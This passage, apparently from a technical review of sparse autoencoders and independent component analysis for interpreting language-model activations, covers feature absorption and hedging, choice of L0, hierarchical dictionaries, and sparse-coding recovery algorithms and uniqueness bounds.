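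For large values, log cosh y grows like the absolute value in an SAE's L1 penalty. At variance 1, the average absolute value is about 0.71 for a Laplace distribution and 0.80 for a Gaussian, so log cosh and the L1 penalty favour similar directions when the sources are sparse.

### Word vectors

*Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA* (Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira, 2023) applied ICA, which has no sparsity penalty, to word vectors with 300 entries and found that a few components accounted for most of a word's meaning. "Ferrari", for example, had large values on one component for cars and another for Italian things.

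To test whether the components were coherent, they took the five words with the highest values on each one and added an intruder word. Their score compares the intruder's distance from the five words with the distances among those words, so a score near 1 means that the five have little in common. ICA scored 1.57, while principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions of greatest variance, scored 1.13. Both methods whiten the data and differ only by a rotation, so the improvement came from information that correlations leave out.

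Yamagiwa and colleagues also fitted ICA separately to word vectors from seven languages. Many components matched across languages, including ones for first names, for ships and the sea, and for plants. They called these components "nearly universal", but their translation test supports a weaker claim. They measured how often the nearest vector in the other language was the correct translation, on average over five languages:

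| Method | Original vectors | After a random linear distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares, fitted to known translations | 84.7% | 55.3% |
| Best rotation, fitted to known translations | 85.0% | 18.7% |
| ICA, fitted to each language alone | 19.5% | 18.6% |
| PCA, fitted to each language alone | 0.9% | 0.6% |

ICA did far better than PCA, which suggests that the languages share some structure that only higher-order statistics reveal. But ICA found the right word less than a quarter as often as the supervised methods did on the original vectors. Its resistance to distortion is a mathematical consequence of whitening, which undoes any invertible linear transformation up to a rotation.

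### A weak baseline

Cunningham and colleagues scored their SAE features and the components of their ICA baseline in the same way. GPT-4 described each feature or component from examples, GPT-3.5 used the description to predict its activity on other text, and the score was the correlation between the predicted and actual activity. SAE features scored much higher than ICA components in the early layers of Pythia-70M, but the two were comparable by layer 4.

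The comparison was uneven. Cunningham and colleagues trained their SAEs on 5 to 50 million activations but ran ICA on about 4 million from the residual stream, because it converged slowly. Liu and Han point out that the ICA code was an unoptimised version of FastICA that ran on a CPU. The smaller sample may have mattered less than the poor convergence, since Liu and Han later obtained readable components from one million activations per layer.

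Cunningham and colleagues also argued that non-Gaussian directions should be interpretable. By the central limit theorem, the cross-talk from many overlapping features is roughly Gaussian, so heavy tails along a direction are a sign of the feature itself. Their evidence was weak, since the correlation between kurtosis and interpretability score across their SAE features was 0.24 according to their text and 0.15 according to their table.

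### ICA Lens

In June 2026 Liu and Han tested ICA more fairly on GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B Base. They collected one million residual-stream activations per layer and ran FastICA on graphics processors. By comparison, each SAE in Gemma Scope, Google's public collection for Gemma 2, was trained on 4 to 16 billion tokens.

Standard FastICA accepts a result only when every component has stopped changing direction, so a few unstable components can make a whole layer fail. Liu and Han made three repairs. They rescaled each activation to length 1, which limits the influence of tokens with enormous activations. They also accepted a layer if 95 per cent of its components had settled, and marked the rest as unstable. If a layer still failed, they halved the number of components and tried again. The first two repairs had a large effect on GPT-2 Small:

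| Activations | All components must settle | 95 per cent must settle |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | 2 of 12 layers accepted | 6 of 12 |
| Rescaled to length 1 | 8 of 12 | 10 of 12 |

But convergence is weak evidence that the components are real. With only 1,000 rescaled activations, 9 of the 12 layers passed the strict test, one more than with a million. With so few points in 768 dimensions, many directions can look non-Gaussian by chance. In theory, rescaling also generally makes independent sources slightly dependent, because it divides all the sources in an activation by the same number, and that number varies between tokens.

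Liu and Han then compared the excess kurtosis of three kinds of direction. Random directions were close to Gaussian, the decoder directions of public SAEs were clearly non-Gaussian, and ICA components were the most non-Gaussian. The ICA result is expected, since ICA searches for non-Gaussian directions. The SAE result is more informative because SAE training doesn't measure kurtosis, and it fits the idea that the two methods respond to some of the same structure.

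To test whether people could interpret the components, annotators examined 50 converged components from each model. They labelled 127 of the 150 with high confidence and found 8 unclear. A second expert wrote test sentences for the 127 labels and judged 121 labels supported and 6 partly supported. One component in GPT-2 Small, labelled "After", had a score of −22.4 on "after" in "I went outside to play after I finished my homework". Replacing "after" with "when" shrank the score to −1.0. Liu and Han did not audit SAE latents in the same way, so these figures cannot be used to rank the two methods.

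In their full list of labels, ten of the 150 components have an excess kurtosis below 1.5, which makes them nearly Gaussian. Annotators found six of these unclear, labelled three with low confidence and only one with high confidence. The theory predicts this pattern, because FastICA has to return as many directions as the user requests, and once it has found the strongly non-Gaussian ones, little in the data determines the rest.

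Liu and Han measured how many preceding tokens each component needed before it responded. Components with higher kurtosis tended to need fewer, with correlations between −0.41 and −0.50. A search for non-Gaussian directions therefore favours detectors of single words and short phrases, which are also the easiest to label.

Liu and Han used two tests from SAEBench, a standard set of benchmarks for SAEs. In one, sparse probing, a simple classifier predicts a property of a text, such as its news category, from only a few components. ICA's average score over eight datasets and two layers per model was competitive with those of the public SAEs and consistently better than PCA's. On one layer of Gemma, ICA also beat SAEs that had small dictionaries.

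The other test, targeted probe perturbation, removes the components most associated with one category. Ideally, this impairs recognition of that category without affecting the others. ICA did better than public SAEs when the test removed a small or medium number of components, but SAEs matched and sometimes beat ICA when it removed more. Liu and Han caution against relying on this test alone, citing a 2026 audit by David Chanin that found it sensitive to its settings. Both tests split every ICA component into a positive and a negative side, so ICA had two features for each component.

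The two methods only partly overlap. For each ICA component, Liu and Han found the SAE direction with the highest cosine similarity, which is 1 for parallel directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Among the audited components in Gemma, the best matches ranged from 0.09 to 0.73, with a median of 0.43. The lowest value is about what the best of 16,000 random directions would reach in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, so that component had no real counterpart in the SAE. The "After" component in GPT-2 Small had a best match of only 0.44, yet the matching latent was the most active one on the same token.

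### One component per dimension

ICA can return at most 768 components for a layer of GPT-2 Small, however many features the layer has. A full set of components reconstructs every activation exactly, whereas an SAE's reconstruction contains errors. When Cunningham and colleagues replaced one layer of Pythia-70M with an SAE's reconstruction, the model's perplexity, a measure of its prediction error, rose from 25 to 40. However, exact reconstruction is not evidence that ICA has found the right components, because any invertible matrix would achieve it.

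Under superposition the mixing matrix is not invertible, so Comon's theorem does not apply. Hyvärinen and Oja explain that when the data do not fit its model, ICA becomes a form of projection pursuit, an older statistical method that looks for the least Gaussian projections of a dataset without assuming that any sources exist.

The pentagon that Elhage and colleagues found, with five features in two dimensions, shows how badly this can turn out. Suppose that the five features are independent and that each has excess kurtosis κ. An output at angle θ then has excess kurtosis

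κ Σcos⁴(θ − θᵢ) / (Σcos²(θ − θᵢ))² = κ (15/8) / (5/2)² = 0.3κ

where θᵢ is the angle of feature i. Both sums are the same for every θ, so the result is 0.3κ in every direction, including the five in which the features lie. Kurtosis gives no more guidance here than it does for Gaussian sources, even though every feature may be extremely sparse. Another measure might pick up a small difference between angles, but ICA would still return two perpendicular directions, and no two features in a pentagon are perpendicular.

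At lower sparsity, their network arranges four features in two pairs of opposite directions, which suits ICA much better. Each pair lies along one axis, and the two axes are perpendicular, so ICA can find both. The sign of each component then shows which feature of the pair is active. Liu and Han allowed for this by labelling the two sides of a component separately, but using both signs at most doubles the number of features ICA can represent.

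Real layers have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, where a strong, sparse feature can stand out against the nearly Gaussian cross-talk from the others. ICA may well find many such features. But all components must be perpendicular after whitening, so each one it finds restricts the rest. Features that overlap with a component already found will be distorted, merged or left out.

The readable labels in Liu and Han's audit do not show how many features a layer has. Cunningham and colleagues trained SAEs with half as many latents as activation dimensions, and these latents were about as interpretable as those of larger SAEs, but the small SAEs reconstructed the activations less accurately. ICA with a full set of components reconstructs the activations exactly, so it has no such error to reveal missing features. Any feature without its own component is spread across the others.

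## What happens when sources occur together

The word "short" always starts with S, and a poem in French is always a text in French. ICA explicitly assumes that sources have no such dependencies. Sparse coding makes a similar assumption implicitly, through its penalty.

### Independence inside the penalty

In 1997 Olshausen and Field described sparse coding as Bayesian estimation. This combines a prior, which states how likely each code is before anyone sees the data, with a measure of how well the code explains the data. Suppose that an activation x equals Dz plus Gaussian noise of variance σ², where D is the dictionary, and that each coefficient in the code z has a Laplace distribution with scale b. The probability of z given x is then proportional to

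exp(−‖x − Dz‖²/2σ²) · exp(−|z₁|/b) · exp(−|z₂|/b) · …

The most probable code makes this product as large as possible. Taking the logarithm, reversing its sign and multiplying by 2σ² turns the product into a quantity to minimise:

‖x − Dz‖² + (2σ²/b) Σⱼ|zⱼ|

This is the SAE loss with λ = 2σ²/b. The penalty is a sum over coefficients because the prior is a product of separate distributions, one for each coefficient, which means the coefficients are assumed to be independent. The same holds for any penalty that adds up over coefficients. *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025) applies this reasoning to SAEs, mainly to show that the loss also treats successive tokens as independent.

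Such a prior allows latents to occur together, but it penalizes combinations by the wrong amount. If a general feature is present on 25 per cent of tokens and a specific one on 5 per cent, always alongside the general one, the pair occurs on 5 per cent of tokens, while independence would predict 1.25 per cent. The TopK rule has no penalty, but it treats every set of k latents equally, so it also contains no information about which latents tend to occur together.

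If two features always occur together in fixed proportions, the data contain only their sum. Zhao (2026) notes in *From Approximation to Emergence* that separating such features reliably requires further assumptions.

### Dependent sources in chemistry and brain imaging

Jutten describes an experiment with two electrodes, one for ammonium and one for potassium, each of which also responded to the other ion. The two concentrations were clearly dependent, and an ICA-based method failed to separate them. A Bayesian method succeeded with only 169 samples. Its average signal-to-interference ratio was 24.4 decibels, so the signal had about 275 times the power of the remaining interference.

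The Bayesian method's prior also treated the concentrations as independent, but it included other knowledge, such as the theoretical slope of an electrode's response and the fact that concentrations cannot be negative. Other evidence could outweigh the "working assumption" of independence, whereas ICA relies on independence to find the mixing. An SAE has the same form as the Bayesian method, but its designers have no comparable knowledge of the dictionary.

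Brain imaging led to a dispute over whether ICA needs independent sources. Researchers apply ICA to functional MRI by treating each scan as a weighted sum of maps, each showing regions that are active together. In 2009 Ingrid Daubechies and colleagues argued that Infomax and FastICA succeed on these data because the maps are sparse. In their tests on artificial maps, the algorithms separated some sparse maps that were dependent and failed to separate some independent maps that were less sparse.

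Vince Calhoun and colleagues replied in 2013 that these experiments did not prove the claim, and that the algorithms do look for maximally independent sources. They attributed the failures to sources whose distributions differed from those the algorithms assume. The two explanations are hard to separate because changing a map's sparsity also changes the shape of its distribution. An on-off map active at 5 per cent of points has an excess kurtosis of about 15, while one active at half of them has an excess kurtosis of −2. An algorithm designed for spiky sources should handle the first and fail on the second, whichever explanation is right. The experiments still suggest that ICA can tolerate some dependence between sources.

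Other researchers built dependence between sources into the model. Independent subspace analysis, which Jean-François Cardoso proposed in 1998 and Hyvärinen and Patrik Hoyer applied to images in 2000, puts sources into groups and allows dependence within a group but not between groups. A matching penalty computes √(Σzⱼ²) for each group, where zⱼ is the strength of source j, and adds the results. Two active sources at strength 1 then add 1.41 to the penalty if they share a group and 2 if they don't, so the second source in a group adds less than the first. In 2011, Rodolphe Jenatton and colleagues arranged atoms in a tree, with a penalty that lets an atom be active only if its parent is.

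### The irrepresentable condition

Statisticians studied a related failure in the lasso, a form of regression with an L1 penalty that selects a few predictors from many. In 2006 Peng Zhao and Bin Yu showed that it reliably selects the right predictors only if they satisfy what they called the irrepresentable condition. In the notation of sparse coding, let A hold the atoms that are truly active, let s list the signs of their coefficients, and let d be any inactive atom. The condition is

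|dᵀA(AᵀA)⁻¹s| < 1

We approximate d as closely as possible by a weighted sum of the active atoms, then add up the weights, reversing the sign of any weight whose atom has a negative coefficient. If the total is greater than 1 or less than −1, the penalty favours the wrong atom, and more data won't help.

Two perpendicular atoms f₁ and f₂ of length 1 are both active at strength 1, and an inactive atom d = (f₁ + f₂)/√2 lies halfway between them. The atom d has weight 1/√2 on each of them, and the two weights add up to √2 ≈ 1.41, so the condition fails. The L1 penalty for the activation f₁ + f₂ is 2 with the true atoms but only 1.41 with d alone.

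This condition depends on how much atoms overlap, not on how often features occur together. In the lasso, the predictors are fixed in advance, whether or not they include d. Dictionary learning can create d during training, which can reduce the training loss when f₁ and f₂ often occur together.

### Feature absorption

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, showed that SAEs do learn such atoms. Suppose that f₂ implies f₁, as "short" implies "starts with S". Because f₂ never occurs alone, an SAE can replace its atom with the merged one and lose nothing:

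| Activation | Code with separate atoms | L0 | L1 cost | Code with merged atom | L0 | L1 cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ | 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| f₁ + f₂ | 1, 1 | 2 | 2 | 0, 1.41 | 1 | 1.41 |

Both codes reconstruct every activation perfectly. The encoder produces the merged code by computing the first latent as ReLU((f₁ − f₂)·x), which is zero whenever f₂ is present. The latent for "starts with S" therefore turns off on "short", even though its atom still points exactly along f₁. Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption.

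The first test used four perpendicular features in 50 dimensions and an SAE with four latents. When the features were independent, the SAE recovered all four. When one feature occurred only alongside another, the SAE merged that pair, as in the table, and still recovered the other two. Even when the specific feature occurred without the general one 5 per cent of the time, the general latent's activation fell from 1.00 to 0.67 whenever both were present.

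In Gemma 2 2B, one latent detected words starting with S with an F1 score of 0.81 but did not respond to "short". A latent for the word "short" responded instead. Its direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the direction of a classifier trained to detect an initial S, about a fifth of the main latent's similarity, but the latent was about five times as active. Removing this latent impaired the model's ability to name the first letter far more than removing any other. The effect disappeared when the classifier's direction was taken out of the latent beforehand, which is good evidence that the latent for "short" had absorbed the letter information.

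Every language-model SAE tested showed absorption, including hundreds of public ones, and the rate was higher in wider and sparser SAEs. The measure probably underestimates absorption, since it counts a case only if the main latents don't activate at all and one other latent clearly dominates.

Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, proves more generally that, in an ideal dictionary with the best possible codes, no feature turns on only while another is active. For two features with perpendicular atoms, the condition requires each to vary above and below its mean while the other is off. A specific feature does not meet this condition because it is always zero when its general feature is off. But two strongly correlated features can meet it if each sometimes occurs strongly without the other. Dictionary learning therefore needs a condition weaker than independence,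 although the experiment with 5 per cent exceptions shows that meeting it does not guarantee clean latents.

A wide dictionary can learn combinations of features even when the features are independent. *Tree SAE* (2026) gives the example of a "red triangle" latent, which can lower L0 even if redness and triangularity are independent, because it replaces two active latents with one. An SAE with latents to spare can add this latent and still keep "red" and "triangle".

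*HiPACE* (2026) analyses the opposite kind of merging, in which a dictionary represents several specific features, such as apple and pear, by one shared direction for fruit. Suppose k specific features are active, each with its own residual of size α, and every active latent adds a penalty of λ. Using the shared direction reduces the penalty by λ(k − 1) but adds an error of kα², so it lowers the total loss when λ exceeds α²k/(k − 1).

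### Too few latents

Absorption comes from the pressure for sparsity and affects SAEs that have room for both features. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) identified another problem, which comes from the reconstruction error and affects SAEs with too few latents.

They trained an SAE with a single latent on two perpendicular features. A short calculation predicts what it should learn. If the latent is active exactly when f₁ is, the decoder's fixed offset can supply the average amount of f₂ when f₁ is absent. The latent's atom then reduces the error most if it includes the difference between that average and the average when f₁ is present:

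| Relation of f₂ to f₁ | Average f₂ without f₁ | Average f₂ with f₁ | Predicted share of f₂ in the atom | What the SAE learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | f₁ alone |
| Occurs only with f₁ | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | f₁ plus about a quarter as much f₂ |
| Positively correlated | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | some f₂, unless the L1 penalty was high |
| Negatively correlated | 0.2 | 0.1 | −0.1 | a negative amount of f₂ |

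Chanin and colleagues call this feature hedging. A stronger L1 penalty removed hedging only for positively correlated features, where the mixed latent was active more often than a pure one. SAEs with two latents learned both correlated pairs correctly, so correlation alone did not cause hedging.

Chanin and colleagues measured hedging in language models by adding 64 latents to a trained SAE and continuing training. If the old latents had contained parts of features that the new latents now represent, the old latents' atoms should change along the new latents' directions. They measured this change and subtracted the change along random directions. On one layer of Gemma 2 2B, they tested widths from 128 to 65,536 latents, and the score stayed above zero at every width. Hedging was much worse at 4,096 latents and below. Some of the score left after the subtraction may have another cause, since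 all trained atoms tend to lie in directions where activations vary most, and random directions do not.

In one example, the new latent responded to CSS style sheets in web pages. The old latent that changed most along the new latent's direction responded to "rel", an HTML attribute that often introduces a link to a style sheet.

### Too few active latents

An SAE can have enough latents but too few active at once. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) generated activations from 50 correlated features, with 11 active on average. An SAE with an L0 of 11 learned the true features. One with an L0 of 18 learned many correctly but mixed others, and in one with an L0 of 5, every latent was a mixture.

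When L0 is set too low, an SAE can have a lower reconstruction error with an incorrect dictionary than with the correct one. With only five latents active, the trained SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73, while an SAE with the true dictionary had 4.88. By mixing correlated features, the trained SAE could partly reconstruct features for which it had no active latent left. In a smaller experiment with a true L0 of 2, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso started training at the correct dictionary but set L0 to 1.8, and the SAE moved away from that dictionary during training. Researchers often compare SAEs by their reconstruction error at a given L0, so at low L0 they would choose an incorrect dictionary over a correct one.

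Lowering L0 to 11 from a value that was too high worked, but raising it from a value that was too low failed because many latents stayed mixed.

The true L0 of a language model is unknown. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimated it from the average overlap between atoms, which was lowest at the correct L0 in their artificial data. On Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, this overlap rose sharply below an L0 of about 200, and SAEs near that value also did best at sparse probing. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100. The estimate is rough because the overlap sometimes barely changed over a wide range of L0 values. There may also be no single correct L0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that the same L0 can be too low for some latents and too high for others. The 2024 absorption study found the clearest first-letter latents at an L0 of 25 to 50 in the first half of Gemma's layers and 50 to 100 in the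 second half.

### Dictionaries with a hierarchy

Chanin and colleagues had suggested hierarchical sparse coding as a possible remedy for absorption. In the example of f₁ and f₂, a simple version of Jenatton's tree penalty is √(z₁² + z₂²) + |z₂|, where z₁ is the parent latent and z₂ is the child latent, so the child is counted twice. The penalty is 2.41 for separate atoms and 2.83 for the fully merged atom, so full absorption no longer lowers it. But it falls to 2.30 if the child atom contains about 0.3 times as much of f₁ as of f₂. This penalty would therefore reduce absorption without eliminating it.

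Matryoshka SAEs, which Bart Bussmann and colleagues introduced in 2025, nest several dictionaries, so that the first 128 latents, for example, must reconstruct the activation without the rest. Suppose the smallest dictionary contains only the latent for f₁. If this latent turns off when the activation is f₁ + f₂, the squared error at that level is 2, compared with 1 if it stays on. The extra error of 1 exceeds the 0.59λ reduction in the L1 penalty unless λ is unusually large.

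However, the inner dictionaries are narrow, which causes hedging. Chanin and colleagues showed that hedging and absorption partly cancel, because hedging adds specific features to a general latent's encoder and absorption subtracts them. On artificial data with one general feature and three specific ones, giving the inner level a quarter of the outer level's weight produced almost perfect latents.

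Chanin and colleagues then trained Matryoshka SAEs with five levels on Gemma 2 2B, giving each level 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one. These did better than both standard and ordinary Matryoshka SAEs on sparse probing, feature splitting and targeted probe perturbation, and still scored well on absorption. But SAEs that gave the inner levels more weight did better on a test of removing spurious concepts, and the researchers could not fully explain why.

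Valérie Costa and colleagues instead changed the encoder to use matching pursuit, which selects the atom that best matches the activation, subtracts its contribution and repeats on the remainder. According to *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026), this encoder captured hierarchical structure in artificial data that ordinary SAEs missed. This greedy selection cannot prevent absorption on its own, though. If the merged atom is already in the dictionary, matching pursuit selects it for f₁ + f₂, because its match is 1.41 while each true atom's is 1.

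Other remedies change which codes the loss favours. *C²R* (2026) attributes splitting and absorption to penalties applied to each activation separately, and reports that penalising inconsistency between activations reduces both without harming reconstruction. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues, 2026) replaces the assumption that neighbouring image patches are independent with a prior that lets them share features. For TopK SAEs on the image model DINOv2, this raised the F1 score of the best latent for each labelled class from 57.5 to 65.4 per cent of a supervised classifier's score, but worsened reconstruction.

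### What the early papers tested

Work in 2022 and 2023 tested only part of this problem. Elhage and colleagues mainly used independent features, but they also trained networks on features that always or never occurred together. Those experiments examined how a network stores such features and did not test whether an SAE can recover them.

Conjecture's successful recovery test included features that tended to occur together, but no feature strictly implied another, and the best SAEs had enough latents for every feature. Later experiments also found that SAEs can recover correlated features under these conditions.

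Cunningham et al. and Bricken et al. mainly evaluated their SAEs on real activations, whose true features are unknown. A latent that fails to activate on "short" can still look like a clean detector of words starting with S if researchers check only the tokens on which it is active. Olshausen and Field's 1997 paper, which both groups cite, explicitly stated the assumption that sources occur independently. With *SynthSAEBench* (2026), researchers can now generate artificial activations and adjust the correlations and hierarchies among their features.

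## Finding a sparse code, by search or in one pass

When there are more sources than sensors, recovering the sources usually requires a nonlinear method (O'Grady, Pearlmutter and Rickard, 2005, *Survey of Sparse and Non-Sparse Methods in Source Separation*). Many of the algorithms in the survey first estimate the mixing matrix and then the sources. For a language model, the second step corresponds to finding the sparse code of an activation x given a known dictionary D.

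Trying every combination of atoms is infeasible, because a dictionary of 16,384 atoms contains about 10⁹⁹ sets of 32. Finding the best sparse code exactly is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time, and practical methods use approximations.

### Three ways to search

A small example with three unit-length atoms in a plane shows how the shortcuts differ. The atoms are a = (1, 0), b = (0.6, 0.8) and c = (0, 1), and the activation is x = 2a + b = (2.6, 0.8), so the correct code is (2, 1, 0).

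Matching pursuit, which Mallat and Zhang published in 1993, builds the code one atom at a time. At each step, it picks the atom with the largest overlap (dot product) with what remains of the activation, and uses that overlap as the atom's strength. Here the first overlaps with a, b and c are 2.6, 2.2 and 0.8, so it picks atom a at strength 2.6, which leaves (0, 0.8). This remainder overlaps with b by 0.64 and with c by 0.8, so it picks c next, which leaves nothing. The resulting code, 2.6, 0, 0.8, is wrong even though it reconstructs the activation perfectly.

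Orthogonal matching pursuit adds a step after each choice, refitting the strengths of all the chosen atoms together by least squares. This often helps, but the method makes the same mistake here because it chooses atoms in the same greedy way.

Basis pursuit considers all the atoms at once. Among the codes that reconstruct x exactly, it takes the one whose absolute values have the smallest sum:

| Code | Sum of absolute values |
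|---|---|
| 2a + b | 3 |
| 2.6a + 0.8c | 3.4 |
| 4.33b − 2.67c | 7 |

Basis pursuit finds the right code here, but if the activation had come from a and c, only matching pursuit would have found it. Standard linear programming software can solve the basis pursuit problem. Pau Bofill and Michael Zibulevsky used the same principle in 2000 to separate more sources than they had sensors.

Real measurements contain noise, so an exact reconstruction is not always desirable. The usual compromise is to minimise

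½‖x − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁

which is the SAE loss for a fixed dictionary, apart from a factor of ½ that only changes the scale of λ. The iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm (ISTA) starts from z = 0 and repeats the update

z ← soft(z + ηDᵀ(x − Dz))

The term x − Dz is the part of the activation that the current code fails to explain. Multiplying by Dᵀ gives its overlap with each atom, and the code moves by a fraction η of those overlaps. Soft thresholding then pulls every entry towards zero by ηλ and sets it to zero if it would cross over. With η = 0.5 and λ = 0.16, the example develops as follows:

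| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 1 step | 1.22 | 1.02 | 0.32 |
| After 2 steps | 1.52 | 1.04 | 0.07 |
| After 3 steps | 1.67 | 1.05 | 0 |
| After many steps | 1.90 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Correct code | 2 | 1 | 0 |

At first, c appears active because it overlaps with b. As a and b explain more of the activation, less remains for c to explain. By the third step, c is no longer active, a correction that a single step cannot make.

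FISTA, which Amir Beck and Marc Teboulle published in 2009, is a faster version of ISTA. It starts each step from a point slightly beyond the latest estimate, in the direction of the last change. After n steps, the upper bound on its error is proportional to 1/n², compared with 1/n for ISTA. Iterative hard thresholding, a related method, keeps the k largest entries after each step without changing their values and sets the rest to zero.

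### When only one sparse code fits

In the plane, any two of the three atoms reconstruct x exactly, so sparsity alone could not identify the correct pair. The general condition for uniqueness uses the dictionary's spark, the smallest number of its atoms that are linearly dependent. If an activation has a code with fewer than spark/2 active atoms, every other code for that activation has more active atoms.

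*On Unbiased Parameter Estimation and Signal Reconstruction* (2026) gives a short proof. If two different codes produce the same activation, D maps their difference to zero, so the difference must have at least as many non-zero entries as the spark. Two codes with k active atoms each can differ in at most 2k entries, so if 2k is less than the spark, no two such codes can produce the same activation. Three atoms in a plane have a spark of 3, so the proof guarantees uniqueness only for codes with a single active atom.

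Computing the spark of a large matrix is intractable, as *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026) points out. The textbook offers mutual coherence as a simpler measure. The coherence μ is the largest absolute overlap between any two different atoms of length 1, and it puts a lower limit on the spark. Suppose that a weighted sum of p atoms is zero, and scale the weights so that the largest is 1. The other p − 1 atoms must cancel the atom with that weight. Each can contribute at most μ, so (p − 1)μ must be at least 1. The spark is therefore at least 1 + 1/μ, and a code with k active atoms is unique if

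k < ½(1 + 1/μ)

*Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) states this bound for dictionaries of language-model features. Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025) state in *DB-KSVD* that orthogonal matching pursuit and L1 minimisation both find the code under the same condition.

The bound cannot certify many atoms, because a large dictionary cannot have a very small coherence. With m atoms in d dimensions, the Welch bound says that

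μ ≥ √((m − d) / (d(m − 1)))

Activations in Gemma 2 2B have 2,304 entries. For a dictionary of 73,728 atoms, 32 times as many, the smallest possible coherence is √(71,424 / (2,304 × 73,727)), or about 0.0205. Then ½(1 + 1/μ) is about 24.9, so the theorem certifies at most 24 active atoms. Researchers run SAEs of that size at an L0 of 80 to 320. The smaller Gemma SAEs in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) also exceed their limits:

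| Atoms | Smallest possible coherence | Most active atoms certified | L0 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 0.0193 | 26 | 43.4 |
| 32,768 | 0.0201 | 25 | 41.5 |
| 73,728 | 0.0205 | 24 | 80 to 320 |

Learned dictionaries are worse than this ideal. A single pair of atoms with an overlap of 0.5 reduces the number of active atoms for which recovery is certified to one. TopK and ReLU SAEs allow no negative latents, so they often learn pairs of nearly opposite atoms, whose coherence is close to 1.

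Exceeding the bound removes the guarantee, but the codes may still be correct, because the theorem has to cover the worst case, in which every overlap is as large as possible and all of them push in the same direction. With 100 active atoms and overlaps of 0.0205, the worst possible cross-talk on another atom is 2.05, about twice the signal from an atom at strength 1. If the overlaps have random signs, they mostly cancel, and typical cross-talk is about 0.2. Coherence also doesn't account for how rare a bad pair is, so two nearly identical atoms ruin the bound for the whole dictionary even if they cause confusion only on the few tokens that involve them. Valentin and colleagues call coherence a "blunt instrument" for this reason.

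Joel Tropp published a finer test in 2004, which adds up the actual overlaps between one atom and k others. If μ₁(k) is the largest such total in the dictionary, orthogonal matching pursuit succeeds whenever μ₁(k) + μ₁(k − 1) < 1. When all overlaps are equal, this test gives the same limit as coherence. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applies it to an SAE dictionary.

The restricted isometry property (RIP) looks at whole groups of atoms. A dictionary has this property at order s if, for every code z with at most s active atoms,

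(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

for some δ below 1. In other words, D roughly preserves the length of sparse codes. If this holds at order 2k, D cannot map the difference between two k-sparse codes to zero, so every such code is unique. Emmanuel Candès showed in 2008 that if δ is also below √2 − 1, about 0.41, L1 minimisation finds the code and tolerates a little noise. Random dictionaries very probably meet the condition once d is a modest multiple of k log(m/k), a far better result than coherence gives.

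An SAE's dictionary is not random, and checking the RIP would mean testing every possible group of atoms. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) propose a weaker condition that covers only the groups that occur in real codes. For each activation, they take the 2k latents with the largest values before TopK and measure how far their atoms are from perpendicular, where a score of zero means exactly perpendicular. For a TopK SAE on Pythia-160M with k = 40, the average score was 0.183, while 80 random directions in the same 768 dimensions would score about 0.10. Atoms whose latents have the largest values on the same activation therefore overlap more than random directions do, though not enormously. A few groups could still be impossible to tell apart despite this average.

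### Storing a feature and reading it

All these guarantees assume that something carries out the search. A language model has to use its own features, but a single neuron in the next layer can only take a weighted sum of the activation and apply a simple nonlinearity. Elhage and colleagues considered it an advantage of linear representations that such a neuron can pick out any feature that has its own direction.

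In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) distinguish linear representation from linear accessibility. Linear representation means that the activation is a weighted sum of feature directions. Linear accessibility means that each feature also has a probe, a fixed vector whose dot product with the activation gives the feature's strength to within a small error. When there are more features than dimensions, linear representation does not guarantee linear accessibility.

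The difference comes from cross-talk, because a probe for one feature also picks up some of every other active feature. If each of k active features can add μ, the total error can reach kμ, so keeping it below ε requires overlaps smaller than ε/k. The number of dimensions needed grows with 1/μ², and therefore with k². A nonlinear search needs only about k log(m/k) dimensions, because it can identify which features caused the cross-talk and subtract them. Garg and colleagues proved that linear probes can't do much better than k², since they need at least on the order of (k²/log k) log(m/k) dimensions however the probes are chosen.

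Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) put numbers to this in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*. For a million features with 100 active at once, and with all constants dropped, the two formulas give:

| How the features are read | Formula | Dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Nonlinear search | k ln(m/k) | about 920 |
| Fixed linear probes | (k²/ln k) ln(m/k) | about 20,000 |

A typical activation with 4,096 entries falls between the two figures, which are only rough because the formulas omit constants that matter. On artificial data, Barin-Pacela and colleagues found that search began to succeed at about twice the first formula's value, which would be 1,840 dimensions here.

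Garg and colleagues showed that adding a bias and a ReLU to each probe does not help much when features are either on or off. A ReLU never reverses the order of two values, so if a probe with a ReLU can separate on from off, so can the plain weighted sum with a suitable threshold. The encoder of a ReLU SAE consists of such probes.

Like the coherence bound, the k² result describes the worst case. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) stresses that it applies to one fixed linear map that must be accurate for every combination of k features. The result does not rule out storing exponentially many features when k is small. In *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, Vompa (2026) analysed a typical case, with random feature directions and a given set of active features. In that case, a number of dimensions that grows only as k log m is enough.

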